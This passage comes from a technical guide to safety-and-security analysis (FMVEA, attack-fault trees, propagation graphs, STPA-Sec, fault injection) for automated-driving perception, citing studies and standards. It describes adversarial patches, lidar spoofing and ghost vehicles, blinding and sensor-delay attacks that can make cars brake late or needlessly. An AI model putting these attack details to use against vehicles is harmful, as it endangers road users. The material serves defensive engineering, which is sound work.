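Showing a false sign: 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99

The same component-level success rate thus gives an 8 per cent chance of one effect and a 99 per cent chance of the other. When the researchers applied this reasoning to published attacks, the estimated success of one hiding method fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent, and that of another from 87.1 to 45.1 per cent. Like the stop-sign simulations, these estimates assume that successes are independent, so they may be too low for attacks whose successes cluster.

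These tests don't establish what the cars would have done in traffic. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles an hour in an empty car park and judged each attack by the sign on the driver's display. This kind of memory also suits signs better than vehicles, because signs don't move. A car that remembered every vehicle until it passed the place where it had detected that vehicle would brake for vehicles that had already driven away.

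### Safeguards that use the same data

Many cars have automatic emergency braking as a last safeguard, but its value depends on where it gets its data. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulation with OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that owners can install in more than 300 car models. The attacks made the software overestimate the distance to the vehicle ahead, misjudge the curve of the lane, or do both. Without safeguards, every attacked run ended in an accident.

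| Safeguard | Accidents prevented, wrong distance | Wrong curve | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Emergency braking with the attacked data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver, command check and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

The emergency braking system divides the distance to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed and brakes if the resulting time is too short. A car driving at 50 miles an hour, 20 metres behind a vehicle doing 30, would reach it in 2.2 seconds, which is short enough for full braking under the study's rule. If the attack adds 38 metres to the distance, the calculated time rises to 6.5 seconds and the system doesn't brake at all. If the braking system had its own sensor, it would use the correct distance.

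An FMVEA table that lists only "emergency braking" as the safeguard would be correct for one of these cars but badly wrong for the other. Listing an independent sensor as a safeguard would also be wrong if the attacker's object can deceive that sensor too.

The last column of results shows that the benefits of safeguards don't simply add up. When both the distance and the curve were wrong, the driver alone prevented 69 per cent of accidents, but the driver and emergency braking together prevented only about half. Emergency braking had priority and overrode the driver, who might have steered back into the lane. This conflict appears only in the results for both safeguards together, because each looks useful in its own row.

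Chen and colleagues injected the errors directly into the network's output, because only some patches cause them. Their figures therefore show what happens if the attack on the component succeeds, not how likely a patch is to cause an accident. Accidents also happened in 12 of the 120 runs without any attack, ten of them when the vehicle ahead suddenly braked to a stop, so the attacks raised the accident rate from 10 to 100 per cent.

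*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, measured only the component's error. The strongest attack on OpenPilot's distance estimate caused an average error of 34 metres when the vehicle ahead was within 20 metres, and about 8 metres at longer range. This experiment alone does not establish whether a car would crash, though errors of this size at close range are alarming. In an FMVEA row, its results can be used for the local effect, and the simulations provide evidence for the vehicle-level effect.

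*ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of end-to-end driving models, proposes a sensible way to measure an attack's effect on driving. It subtracts the deviation that occurs without the attack and counts the attack as successful only if the extra deviation stays large over several consecutive time steps. Averaging over the whole run can hide a short but dangerous error, and a single time step may contain only noise.

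### Effects that one row can state

A single row can state the local effect of an attack, provided that it includes the distance, duration and direction of the error. It can also state the vehicle-level effect if no later component can correct the error. In the example car, the planner receives objects only from the tracker, so "stopped vehicle deleted and not recovered" leads to "car does not brake for it". Most other rows need more information:

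| Attack | What the row can state | What else decides the vehicle-level effect |
|---|---|---|
| Patch hides the vehicle from the camera detector | No camera box over a given range of distances | Fusion rule, lidar, tracker settings, speed |
| Object hides from both detectors | No box from either detector | Whether the car has another sensor that the object cannot deceive |
| False lidar points change the distance | Size and direction of the error | Whether emergency braking uses the same distance |
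| Patch shifts the box for three frames | False sideways movement | How long the tracker keeps the false track, and whether it enters the lane |
| Attack slows the detector | Delay in seconds | Speed and remaining distance |

Speed alone can change the outcome completely. Suppose a patch hides the stopped vehicle from the camera until the car is 40 metres away, the fusion rule requires a camera box, and the tracker needs 0.4 seconds to confirm the vehicle. With the two braking rates from the stop-sign study, the results would be:

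| Speed | Braking rate | Detection needed by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 6.0 m/s² | 22 m | Car stops in time |
| 50 km/h | 3.4 m/s² | 34 m | Car stops in time |
| 90 km/h | 6.0 m/s² | 62 m | Collision at about 59 km/h |
| 90 km/h | 3.4 m/s² | 102 m | Collision at about 74 km/h |

The component, the threat mode and the local effect are the same in all four cases. If the team enters "late braking" without a speed, a reader cannot tell whether it means a slightly uncomfortable stop or a fatal crash. The system status column should therefore give at least the speed and distance, and the team needs separate rows where a different speed changes the severity rating.

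Giving each combination of conditions its own row works when there are few conditions. With two speeds, two braking rates, two fusion rules and two tracker settings, the patch alone would need 16 rows. Propagation graphs and attack-fault trees represent such combinations more compactly, and the FMVEA row can refer to the graph or tree for the vehicle-level effect.

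## Methods that cover combinations and propagation

An FMVEA row can't show two modest events that are dangerous only together, or an error that grows as it passes through the perception pipeline. Other methods cover these cases, and most can start from a finished FMVEA table. They all take extra work, and none covers everything.

### Joining rows in an attack-fault tree

An attack-fault tree connects failures and attacks to the hazard they could cause. An AND gate means that all the events below it must occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. For the example car, the hazard at the top is "car does not brake in time for the stopped vehicle". Suppose fusion keeps an object if either detector reports it, and the team takes six events from its FMVEA rows:

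| Event | Description | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| C | Camera delivers no image | Fault |
| P | Patch hides the vehicle from the camera detector | Attack |
| L | Lidar stops working | Fault |
| B | Laser blinds the lidar | Attack |
| S | Specially shaped object hides the vehicle from both detectors | Attack |
| T | Software error makes the tracker delete the vehicle | Fault |

The tree then says:

Hazard = T OR [(C OR P OR S) AND (L OR B OR S)]

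A cut set is a group of events that together cause the hazard. It is minimal if removing any one event would leave a group that no longer causes the hazard. Multiplying out the square brackets gives nine pairs. Because S is on both sides, one of these is S with itself, which is the single event S. The four other pairs that contain S are not minimal, because S alone is enough. The six minimal cut sets are therefore {T}, {S}, {C, L}, {C, B}, {P, L} and {P, B}.

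This result depends on the team using the same name for the shaped object in the camera and lidar rows. With two names, the tree would have ten minimal cut sets, and the object would appear only in two-event cut sets, as if an attacker had to deceive each sensor separately. Software can find the cut sets of a very large tree, but it cannot detect that two differently named events have the same physical cause. Heavy spray also needs a single name because it can degrade both sensors.

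*Model-based Safety and Security Co-Analysis using Component Attack Fault Trees* (Grechi, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) makes shared causes explicit. Every event in its trees has a yes/no field for whether it occurs in two or more components at the same time, and can list the other events it causes. Filling in this yes/no field for each FMVEA row would take little effort and would prompt analysts to ask whether an event affects several components at once. VDA lists common cause analysis as a separate method from FMEA.

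The tree also shows the effect of the fusion rule. If fusion requires both detectors to report an object, the AND gate becomes an OR gate, and any one of the six events is enough to cause the hazard. That rule makes needless braking, a different hazard, less likely because a false detection from one sensor would no longer be enough to trigger braking. The team needs a separate tree for each hazard because a change that makes one hazard less likely can make another more likely.

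#### What happens when the tree leaves out redundancy

An earlier paper by the same group, Grechi, de Oliveira and colleagues, in *Integrating Attack-Fault Trees in the ODE Metamodel* (2025), contains a tree for an automated vehicle with cameras and a lidar. The hazard is a rear collision after the vehicle brakes for no reason. Any of three things can cause the braking:

- The front camera delivers a wrong picture, because the image is blurred or the recognition system has a fault.
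- An attacker gets into the vehicle, by forcing a door or copying the key signal, and installs false lidar software from a USB stick.
- An attacker gains access to the network and replaces the vehicle computer's software remotely.

This tree has five minimal cut sets. Two of them contain a single event, so a blurred camera image alone appears to cause the hazard. Grechi and colleagues note that the cameras and lidar can back each other up, but say they left this out for lack of space. If both sensors had to be wrong before the vehicle braked, the blurred image would appear only in sets of three events, together with a break-in and a software change. The smallest set would then be the remote attack, with two events.

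The simplification does little harm in the paper, which aimed to extend a data format for exchanging such analyses, but in a real analysis it would direct attention to the wrong component. The tree also includes only attacks that change software, and none that go through the scene in front of the sensors. An FMVEA with an entry-point column would add the missing attacks, which use a patch or a shaped object.

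#### Rating the cut sets

Faults have probabilities, but attacks usually have only ratings such as "low" or "high". Steiner and Liggesmeyer, in *Qualitative and Quantitative Analysis of CFTs Taking Security Causes into Account*, keep the two apart. They use component fault trees, in which every component has its own small tree and the trees are connected in the same way as the components. The rules for combining events are:

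| Gate | Probability of faults | Likelihood of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Multiply the probabilities | Take the lowest rating |
| OR | 1 minus the product of (1 − each probability) | Take the highest rating |

The method rates a multi-step attack by its least likely step. It does not multiply the likelihoods of the steps because they are not independent. An attacker who has managed the first step will most probably try the next.

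The example is a hospital infusion pump that might deliver the wrong dose without an alarm. Six of the seven minimal cut sets for this failure contain only faults, and the most probable of these has a probability of 1 in 10 million. In the seventh, an attacker plugs a cable into the pump and logs in through a service that requires no password. Both steps are rated high, so the set is also rated high. An ordinary fault tree would have left out this attack and shown 1 in 10 million as the probability of the most likely set.

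For the example car, suppose that the camera and lidar each fail in 1 approach out of 100,000 and the tracker in 1 out of 10 million. The patch is rated high because a working pattern is public, the shaped object medium, and the laser low because it is hard to aim at a moving car. The cut sets then have these ratings:

| Minimal cut set | Probability of the faults | Likelihood of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
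| Tracker error | 10⁻⁷ | – |
| Shaped object | – | Medium |
| Camera fault and lidar fault | 10⁻¹⁰ | – |
| Camera fault and laser | 10⁻⁵ | Low |
| Patch and lidar fault | 10⁻⁵ | High |
| Patch and laser | – | Low |

The rules also rate the hazard as a whole, here at about 2 × 10⁻⁵ and "high". This rating is misleading because nearly all of the probability comes from the two sets that also need an attack, and "high" comes from a set that also needs a rare lidar fault. The shaped object, which needs no fault, affects neither value. The list of cut sets is much more useful than the combined rating.

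Steiner and Liggesmeyer recommend avoiding sets that contain only attacks, by adding safeguards so that a fault must also occur. If the example car had a radar that the shaped object could not deceive, the object would cause the hazard only when the radar also failed. This is good advice, but the resulting probability applies to one car approaching the object once. If the radar fails in 1 approach out of 100,000 and 10,000 cars pass the object, the chance that at least one of them has a failed radar is about 10 per cent.

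#### From the table to the tree and back

FMVEA comes early in this work. Steiner (2016), in *Integrating Security Concerns into Safety Analysis of Embedded Systems*, describes four steps: find the hazard, work back to the faults that could cause it, add attacks, and analyse the result. He suggests using FMVEA to find the attacks, as well as failure modes and some of their causes and effects. He also converts its attack scores into ratings for use in a tree, with 4 to 6 as low, 7 to 9 as medium and 10 to 12 as high. The patch scores 6 or 8, depending on how the team interprets "reachability", so its rating would be low or medium.

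Steiner applied his trees to an off-road robot, an adaptive cruise control, a farming system and the infusion pump. In each case he found causes of failure that would not have appeared in a tree without attacks. This shows that adding attacks is worthwhile, but the trees may still leave out important combinations.

The team can then enter the cut sets in the FMVEA table. The patch row would refer to {P, L} and {P, B}, and its safeguard would change from "lidar" to "lidar, unless it has failed or a laser blinds it". The rows for the shaped object would refer to {S}.

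The main weakness of these trees is that they treat each event as either occurring or not. Suppose the patch hides the stopped vehicle from the camera detector between 100 and 70 metres, and the laser blinds the lidar between 60 and 30 metres. Both events have occurred, so the tree predicts the hazard, but at least one detector can see the vehicle at every distance. Some trees have gates for the order of events, but distance and duration are still awkward to include.

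### The System Error Propagation Graph

*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) proposes the System Error Propagation Graph (SEPG), which records how an error changes as it moves through the pipeline. Each node is an attack, an error in a component, or a physical consequence such as a collision. Each arrow between nodes carries a condition, such as "camera dominates sensor fusion". An arrow can start from several nodes, for example when a camera error and a lidar error enter fusion together.

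Each node has six attributes. The values below are illustrative and describe the patch and a false vehicle (a "ghost") that an attacker creates with lidar pulses:

| Attribute | Meaning | Patch on the stopped vehicle | Moving lidar ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | How exactly the attacker controls the error | Medium | Medium |
| Continuity | Whether the error lasts over successive frames | Medium | Medium |
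| Intensity | How far the error exceeds ordinary faults | High | High |
| Dynamic target | Whether the attacked car is moving | Yes | Yes |
| Dynamic impact | Whether the error itself changes over time | No | Yes |
| Distance | How close the error is to the attacked car | Medium, then close | Medium |

Rules determine how these values change. By default, an error passes its attributes on to the next error. An attack that works in fewer than 90 per cent of frames can have at most medium continuity, but tracking can raise this to high because the tracker fills in missing frames. Prediction, which estimates where tracked objects will go, can turn an error at medium distance into one close to the car. Only errors close to the car can cause braking or a collision.

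#### Two paths for a ghost vehicle

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, an attacker wants a car to brake hard for a ghost obstacle. In the direct path, false lidar points cause a false detection, which passes through fusion to the planner. This path requires a ghost close to the car, but creating one less than five metres away is difficult against modern lidars and robust detectors. They therefore consider the path correct in principle but not always practical.

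The other path uses a moving ghost at medium distance. The tracker assigns it a track, and the prediction stage projects its movement forward. For example, the car might be travelling at 25 metres a second, with the ghost 30 metres ahead in the next lane, travelling at 20 metres a second and drifting towards the car's lane at 1 metre a second. In three seconds, the ghost would be 15 metres ahead and would have moved 3 metres sideways, roughly into the car's path. The planner may therefore brake now, even though the attacker never had to create a ghost at close range.

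Zhang and colleagues consider this path more feasible with existing equipment, but they base this on published experiments and did not test the complete attack on a moving car. They also say that attacks through tracking and prediction need high precision and continuity, and that the real-world reliability of lidar spoofing is unclear. The path justifies adding a row and running a test, but not a high likelihood rating.

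The ghost also reveals a gap in the example car's FMVEA, because the function matrix has no column for prediction. Localisation, the step that estimates the car's own position, is missing too. Zhang and colleagues shifted that estimate by less than a metre in recorded data, and in one case the prediction software then expected another vehicle to accelerate towards the car. This could happen even when perception and tracking are working correctly. The team should add prediction and localisation as components with their own failure and threat modes.

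#### Missing tests and overlooked attacks

Zhang and colleagues built their graphs from 121 papers on attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones. Only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested against a system with sensor fusion. The arrow from the camera's error to the final list of objects therefore has the condition "camera only" for the patch that removes an object. The example car also has a lidar, so the team can't copy a published success rate into the vehicle-level effect column without testing whether the attack still works with fusion.

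The graphs also revealed 12 attack routes that researchers had largely overlooked. Some combine known attacks, for example by coordinating interference with the camera and the lidar. Others exploit a connection between components, for example by delaying one sensor so that fusion combines data from different moments. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated three of the 12 on recorded data, but the other nine are still proposals.

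The details of a real system can block an error path that looks plausible. One published attack uses objects around a parked car to make the prediction software expect the car to move. Apollo may not run prediction for an object moving too slowly, so the error would stop there. An FMVEA team therefore has to draw the graph for its own car's software rather than copy one from the literature.

#### Effort and limits

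Most of the graph's arrows come from the FMVEA's connection matrix, and its nodes come from the failure and threat modes. Analysts can then use the graph to add the conditions behind each vehicle-level effect to the FMVEA table. For the patch, "late braking" would become "late braking if the camera dominates fusion and the error lasts until the vehicle is close".

In a survey of 15 specialists in vehicle security, 73 per cent thought that an expert could draw a graph for a familiar paper in less than an hour. Two analysts working independently on 20 attack rows might need up to 40 hours between them, plus time to settle their differences. At least 90 per cent of the specialists rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53 per cent approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. Each specialist assessed a graph of a paper they had written or knew well, so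 the survey provides little evidence about whether the method helps people find unknown attacks.

Zhang and colleagues also had three language models from 2025 draw graphs from the papers. Between 65 and 70 per cent of the results contained no errors, and at most 5 per cent contained several. Newer models would probably do better, but somebody would still have to check the conditions against the car's software.

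An SEPG is qualitative, so it doesn't give the probability of a collision. It covers only systems with separate modules, so it would be of little use for an end-to-end driving model. It also starts from attacks, so a team that wants to include spray or a failed camera has to add those nodes from the FMVEA.

### Starting from the vehicle with STPA-Sec

Attack-fault trees built from FMVEA rows and propagation graphs both depend on a list of things that can go wrong in components. STPA-Sec, one of the methods tried on the autonomous boat, instead asks which control actions could lead to a loss such as a collision. For the example car, the most important action is braking:

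| How braking becomes unsafe | Example | Possible causes in the FMVEA table |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not brake | It drives into the stopped vehicle | Both detectors miss the vehicle; tracker reports it as moving |
| The car brakes when it should not | It stops for a ghost with traffic close behind | False lidar points; false track |
| The car brakes too late | It starts braking 40 m from the vehicle at 90 km/h | Slow detector; intermittent detection |
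| The car stops braking too soon | It releases the brakes while still approaching | Tracker loses the vehicle during braking |

The last line is easy to miss in a component table, where "tracker deletes an object" usually suggests that the car never brakes. STPA-Sec also considers all the controllers that can act on the brakes, so it would suit an analysis of the conflict between a driver and an emergency braking system that overrides them.

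Working back from the vehicle also gives "late" a definite meaning. At 90 kilometres an hour and with hard braking, for example, a detector must report the stopped vehicle from at least 62 metres away, so a first report at 55 metres is late. There is no obvious way to derive this limit in an FMVEA that begins with the detector.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) proposes a more formal version of the same reasoning. It starts from hazardous vehicle behaviour and derives the sequences of errors in individual modules that could cause it. For a detector, such a sequence might be "no box in any frame between 70 and 50 metres", which an engineer can test directly.

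#### Whether a better table would be enough

A well-maintained FMVEA table can arguably cover both combinations and propagation. The vehicle-level effect column can state the speed, the distance and the fusion rule, and the team can add rows for known combinations. Engineers who already use FMEA need no new training. This may well be enough for a simple driver-assistance system with one sensor and few operating conditions.

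It works less well for the example car, whose seven components have about 28 failure modes. That makes 378 possible pairs before the team adds any attacks. Nobody is likely to write 378 extra rows, and most would be pointless. The team needs a way to choose the pairs that matter, and the effect column cannot provide one because somebody has to know the effect before entering it.

Some hazards also come from several small errors that are each within tolerance, so there is no component failure to list. Analysts can find these hazards with STPA-Sec because they start by asking why the car might brake too late, whether or not a component has failed.

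*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) defines a perception error as safety-relevant if and only if it changes the planner's safety decision. A false object in a neighbouring lane, for example, may cause no reaction. Using this definition to decide which errors to pursue works well for single errors but is risky for combinations. If the camera detector misses the stopped vehicle and the lidar detector finds it, the planner's decision doesn't change, so the miss would count as irrelevant. The team should still keep the row for that miss, because it is one of the two failures in the cut set {P, L}.

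Because STPA-Sec starts from the vehicle, a team can conclude that the car must not miss a stopped vehicle without learning that a printed pattern can cause such a miss. To learn this, the team needs people who know the detector or an FMVEA that has already recorded the weakness. STPA-Sec also took more hours than FMVEA in the study of the autonomous boat.

Starting from the vehicle seems better overall for automated driving, provided that the team then uses FMVEA to look for causes. The vehicle analysis supplies limits such as the 62 metres, and the FMVEA table lists the components and weaknesses that could lead to a violation of those limits. A team with a finished FMVEA can keep it, apply the four questions about braking to the existing rows, and look for answers that no row covers.

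### Errors of classification

Misclassifications should be analyzed separately because their consequences depend on how the car uses the class. In 2019, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki proposed a version of FMEA for this purpose, Classification Failure Mode Effects Analysis (CFMEA). According to the survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), CFMEA identifies failure modes and levels of risk in perception models.

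For the example car, a table that considers classes separately might divide the single failure mode "wrong class" like this:

| Actual object | Reported class | Likely behaviour of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped lorry | Road sign | May not brake |
| Stopped lorry | Car | Brakes as it should |
| Plastic bag | Pedestrian | Brakes needlessly |
| Car | Motorcycle | Brakes, but may expect different movements |

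The distinction is useful because an attacker can choose the most harmful confusion, while ordinary errors are spread over many. It also makes the analysis longer, since six classes have 30 possible confusions and ten have 90. An FMVEA can list the conditions and attacks that cause each confusion, and the class analysis can assign each one a separate severity in the table.

Looking only at pairs of classes can still be misleading, because a wrong label can also disrupt tracking and prediction. Zhang and colleagues tested the confusion in the last line of the table, which appears fairly harmless because the vehicle should avoid hitting either a car or a motorcycle. In one demonstration, they switched a nearby car's label from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the old track with its history. The new track was too short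 for the prediction software to use, so the real car had no predicted path.

This kind of attack may be easier than hiding a vehicle, because the detector still detects an object in the right place. Apollo and Autoware also use an object's class in tracking, but the demonstration used a different tracker and only one scene. The sensible response in an FMVEA is to add "class changes between frames" as a failure mode and test it on the car's own tracker.

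### Fault injection and closed-loop simulation

Trees, graphs and STPA-Sec all produce predictions about what the car will do. Engineers can test these predictions by fault injection, deliberately putting an error into a working system and observing the result. For example, they can remove the camera's bounding boxes for two seconds, shift an object to one side or delay the lidar data, all without a real patch or laser.

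Fault injection predates most research on attacks against fusion. Rao, Pathrose and colleagues (2019), in *An Approach for Validating Safety of Perception Software in Autonomous Driving Systems*, developed a tool that inserts faults at several levels of a central computer for automated driving. They used recorded road data instead of simulated data to gain more confidence in the system before testing it in a vehicle.

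Recorded data are realistic, but they do not change in response to the car's actions. If an injected error makes the software brake, the next recorded image still shows the road as it looked without braking. A closed-loop simulation updates the scene as the car moves, so engineers can see whether the car recovers or crashes. However, the simulated images and laser returns are less realistic, and a detector may respond to them differently. It therefore makes sense to use recordings to study how a component's error affects fusion and tracking, and simulation to study what the vehicle then does.

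#### A delayed lidar

Zhang and colleagues injected a delay into BEVFusion, a widely used neural network that combines camera and lidar data. When the lidar data arrived one second late, some objects appeared in the wrong place and others disappeared, including a vehicle 10 metres ahead, even though the camera images were up to date. Earlier research had mostly considered delays of less than half a second, but some published attacks can slow detection by more than eight seconds.

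The result comes from a demonstration on recorded data, and BEVFusion is particularly sensitive to late lidar data, so other fusion software might be less affected. The result is still useful for the example car, whose table has a row for late camera images but none for late lidar sweeps. At 90 kilometres an hour, the car travels 25 metres in one second, so the two sensors would capture noticeably different scenes. The team should add the row and consider a simple safeguard, such as rejecting lidar data that are too old. This safeguard also needs testing, because rejecting the data would leave the car with only its camera.

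#### Choosing what to inject

An FMVEA table is a good source of tests because each failure mode describes an error that engineers can inject. Testing all 378 pairs at two speeds, with ten runs for each combination, would take 7,560 simulated drives. Engineers can instead use the minimal cut sets to select the pairs that should cause the hazard, and the propagation graph to estimate when each error must begin and how long it must last.

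Some of the runs should use randomly chosen pairs, because a team that tests only the predicted combinations will not find the ones the tree missed. If a random pair causes a collision that the tree did not predict, the tree is missing an event or has a wrong gate.

The number of runs also limits what the team can conclude. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a given combination causes a collision in less than 1 per cent of runs, the team needs 299 independent runs without a collision. With only ten runs, it could easily miss a combination that causes a collision in 5 per cent of runs.

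The results belong in the vehicle-level effect column, together with the speed, the number of runs and the software version. The likelihood rating should not change, even if every run with an injected error ends in a collision, because only physical tests can show whether an attacker could produce the error on a real road.

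## Reviewing a finished FMVEA and using it in a safety case

Reviewers of an FMVEA table often had no part in writing it. They may work for an independent assessor or for a carmaker that buys its perception system from a supplier. They can find most weak rows without repeating the analysis, because perception rows tend to have errors in the same few places.

VDA advises carmakers who take over a supplier's analysis to check formalities first, such as the version, approval status and system boundaries, and then to compare the supplier's assumptions with their own vehicle. In VDA's example, a sensor works reliably up to 85 °C, but the carmaker mounts it where the temperature can reach 100 °C, which creates a new risk to assess. For perception, the main assumptions to compare are speed, camera position and the fusion rule. A supplier who assumed 50 kilometres an hour may have rated a late detection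 as harmless, although it would cause a collision at 90.

### Six checks

The checks begin with missing rows, since a reviewer can't assess the ratings or countermeasures of a threat that nobody entered.

1. Look for perception components that have failure rows but no threat rows. This usually means that the security specialists examined only networks and control units. A threat category marked "does not apply" should have its reason beside it.

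2. Look for "fusion compensates", or just "lidar", in the safeguard column. The team should have evidence that one cause can't mislead both sensors. VDA recommends common cause analysis for testing redundancy, and suggests searching the electronics, the software, the development process and the development tools. The road is not on that list, so a team could follow it and still miss spray or a specially shaped object.

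3. Recalculate the likelihood score of one attack that comes through the scene. If the team scored reachability as network access, a printed patch will have too low a score, and so will every similar row.

4. Look for effects that stop at "misclassification" or "degraded perception". These are local effects, so the severity rating next to them has no basis. Two rows that end in the same collision may then get different severities, as in the highway-pilot FMEA.

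5. Compare each countermeasure with the attack's entry point. The sign of trouble is encryption or a signature as the only defence against a patch. VDA's own example for traffic sign recognition has a similar gap. Its cybersecurity entry covers tampering with camera data or software and omits stickers on signs, although the map data it recommends as a backup would help against them.

6. Look for a date, a software version and a trigger for revision. Without the version, a reader can't tell which trained network the ratings describe.

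If several components fail the first check, it is probably quicker to return the table than to continue.

### A weak row and its replacement

Suppose the supplier of the example car delivers the row shown in the second column below. The car's fusion drops any object that the camera detector does not report, and the patch hides the stopped vehicle until the car is 40 metres away.

| Column | As delivered | Rewritten | Reason for the change |
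|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Camera | Camera detector | The camera records the patch correctly |
| Threat mode | Tampering | Scene manipulation | Nobody has changed any data |
| Vulnerability | Adversarial attack | Network loses confidence when certain patterns are in view | An attack is not a weakness |
| Threat agent | Hacker | Hacker; someone who wants to injure a passenger | Their motivation differs |
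| Entry point | Blank | Road, through the camera | Shows which countermeasures can work |
| System status | Driving | 90 km/h, stopped vehicle in the lane | The outcome depends on speed |
| Local effect | Misclassification | No camera box until 40 m | Gives the distance at which detection resumes |
| Vehicle-level effect | None, fusion compensates | Car brakes too late and hits the vehicle at about 59 km/h, even with hard braking | Fusion drops the lidar's detection |
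| Severity | Marginal | Catastrophic | Follows from the collision |
| Attack probability | 6 | 8 for the hacker, 10 for the other attacker | Anyone can reach the scene from a public road |
| Safeguard | Lidar | None at present | The lidar has no influence under this fusion rule |
| Countermeasure | Encrypted camera link | Adversarial training; fusion keeps objects that only the lidar reports | Encryption does not protect the scene |
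| Evidence | Blank | Patch tests at several distances; simulated drives at 50 and 90 km/h | Lets a reviewer check the effect |
| Revision | Blank | Date, network version, next review, triggers | The ratings apply to one version |

The ratings should stay as they are until the team has tested the new fusion rule. If the lidar detector then reliably reports the vehicle from at least 62 metres, the team can enter the lidar as a safeguard, noting the exceptions found in the attack-fault tree. The team also has to revise the row for false lidar points, because the new rule makes them more dangerous.

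An FMVEA entry that counts an attentive driver as a safeguard needs to include the driver's reaction time. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react at 90 kilometres an hour travels about 62 metres before touching the brake. Pavlitska and colleagues rate crashes from adversarial inputs as uncontrollable because a car at automation level 4 or above does not rely on a driver to take over.

### Claims that the table can support

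A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. An FMVEA can help show that the team considered the listed threat modes for each component of a given software version. If the columns are complete, it can also help show that every listed threat has a rating, a countermeasure and a person responsible for it.

The table can't show that its list is complete. VDA warns that an FMEA covers only known states, which applies here too, and attackers can invent methods that no team has listed. The table also can't show that a countermeasure works or that the vehicle is robust. An assessor can therefore accept the table as support for the claim that the team considered scene manipulation for both detectors, but would need test results to accept that the perception system withstands adversarial patches.

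*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives an example of a fuller argument. It applies ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification for AI safety in road vehicles, to a road sign detector. The argument connects requirements for the whole system to requirements for the network, then to the training data and finally to the test results. One requirement is that the detector correctly detects stop signs within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames.

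That requirement is reasonable for ordinary signs but offers little protection against an attacker, because it applies to an average detection rate. Suppose one sign in 100 carries a patch that hides it in every frame, and the detector finds the other 99 in 96 per cent of frames. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, the overall rate is 0.99 × 96 = 95.04 per cent, which meets the requirement even though the detector never finds the patched sign.

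Hawkins also lists the conditions in which the detector must perform well, including rain, fog, glare and damaged or partly hidden signs, but not patterns made to mislead it. This omission is not an error, because his example addresses the network's ordinary limitations and he does not claim that it covers every requirement of the specification. But a team that copied the example's structure would have no evidence for the patch row.

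His fog test is a better model for such evidence. Engineers added increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images until the detector fell below its required score. The chosen network met that score up to a haze level of 0.5. A team could test patches in the same way by increasing their size. This would give a limit for the patterns tested, although someone might still design a stronger one.

The evidence that a row needs depends on its component:

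| Component | Evidence that its threat rows should point to |
|---|---|
| Camera | Tests with bright lamps and lasers, including how often the car notices that the image is unusable |
| Lidar | Spoofing and blinding tests on the same sensor model |
| Camera detector | Physical patch tests by distance, with the longest run of misses; miss rate on ordinary vehicles after adversarial training |
| Lidar detector | Tests with unusually shaped objects and with materials that absorb laser light |
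| Fusion | Common cause analysis that includes the scene; tests with both detectors wrong and with late data |
| Tracker | Injected runs of misses, shifted boxes and changes of class |
| Planner | Closed-loop drives, with the speed, the number of runs and the vehicle-level violation rate |

Rows for intrusions, such as a replaced network file, should cite penetration tests and proof that the car rejects unsigned files. When a vehicle-level effect depends on several rows, the safety case can refer to an attack-fault tree or a propagation graph.

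### What the standards require

No single standard covers the whole patch row. The six that matter most divide the work as follows:

| Standard | Edition | Safety analysis | Malicious inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | HARA, then analyses of the design from causes to effects and from effects to causes | Covers malfunctions and leaves the analysis of attacks to cybersecurity |
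| ISO/SAE 21434 | First, 2021 | TARA | Its main subject, although two of its three example rating methods underrate a patch |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Search for situations in which a system without faults behaves unsafely | Concerned with the system's own limitations rather than attackers |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Analysis of the AI system's outputs and, where reasonably practicable, of its parts | Scope lists inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, but not attacks |
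| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Safety case with a rigorous justification of its claims | Names adversarial vulnerabilities |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | Applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving in an annex | Recognises that safety and cybersecurity affect each other |

The weakness in the patch row is the network's sensitivity to certain patterns, which falls mainly under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, while the attacker falls under ISO/SAE 21434. The safety and security teams can therefore each assume that the other has dealt with it. A reviewer should ask for that row to reference both the safety and the security analysis.

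ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards. In *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"*, Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025) explain that engineers first design the system under ISO 26262 and assign safety requirements to its parts, then apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the parts that use AI. An FMVEA of the camera detector fits into the second stage, but analysts need the results of the first to rate severity.

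ISO/TS 5083 may bring safety and security closer together. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, lists its Annex B as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI", but his slides predate publication, so the final title may differ. Armato and colleagues find that ISO/TS 5083, UL 4600 and related documents mostly provide qualitative guidance or general requirements, without a method for calculating how failures and attacks influence each other.

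#### Editions and dates

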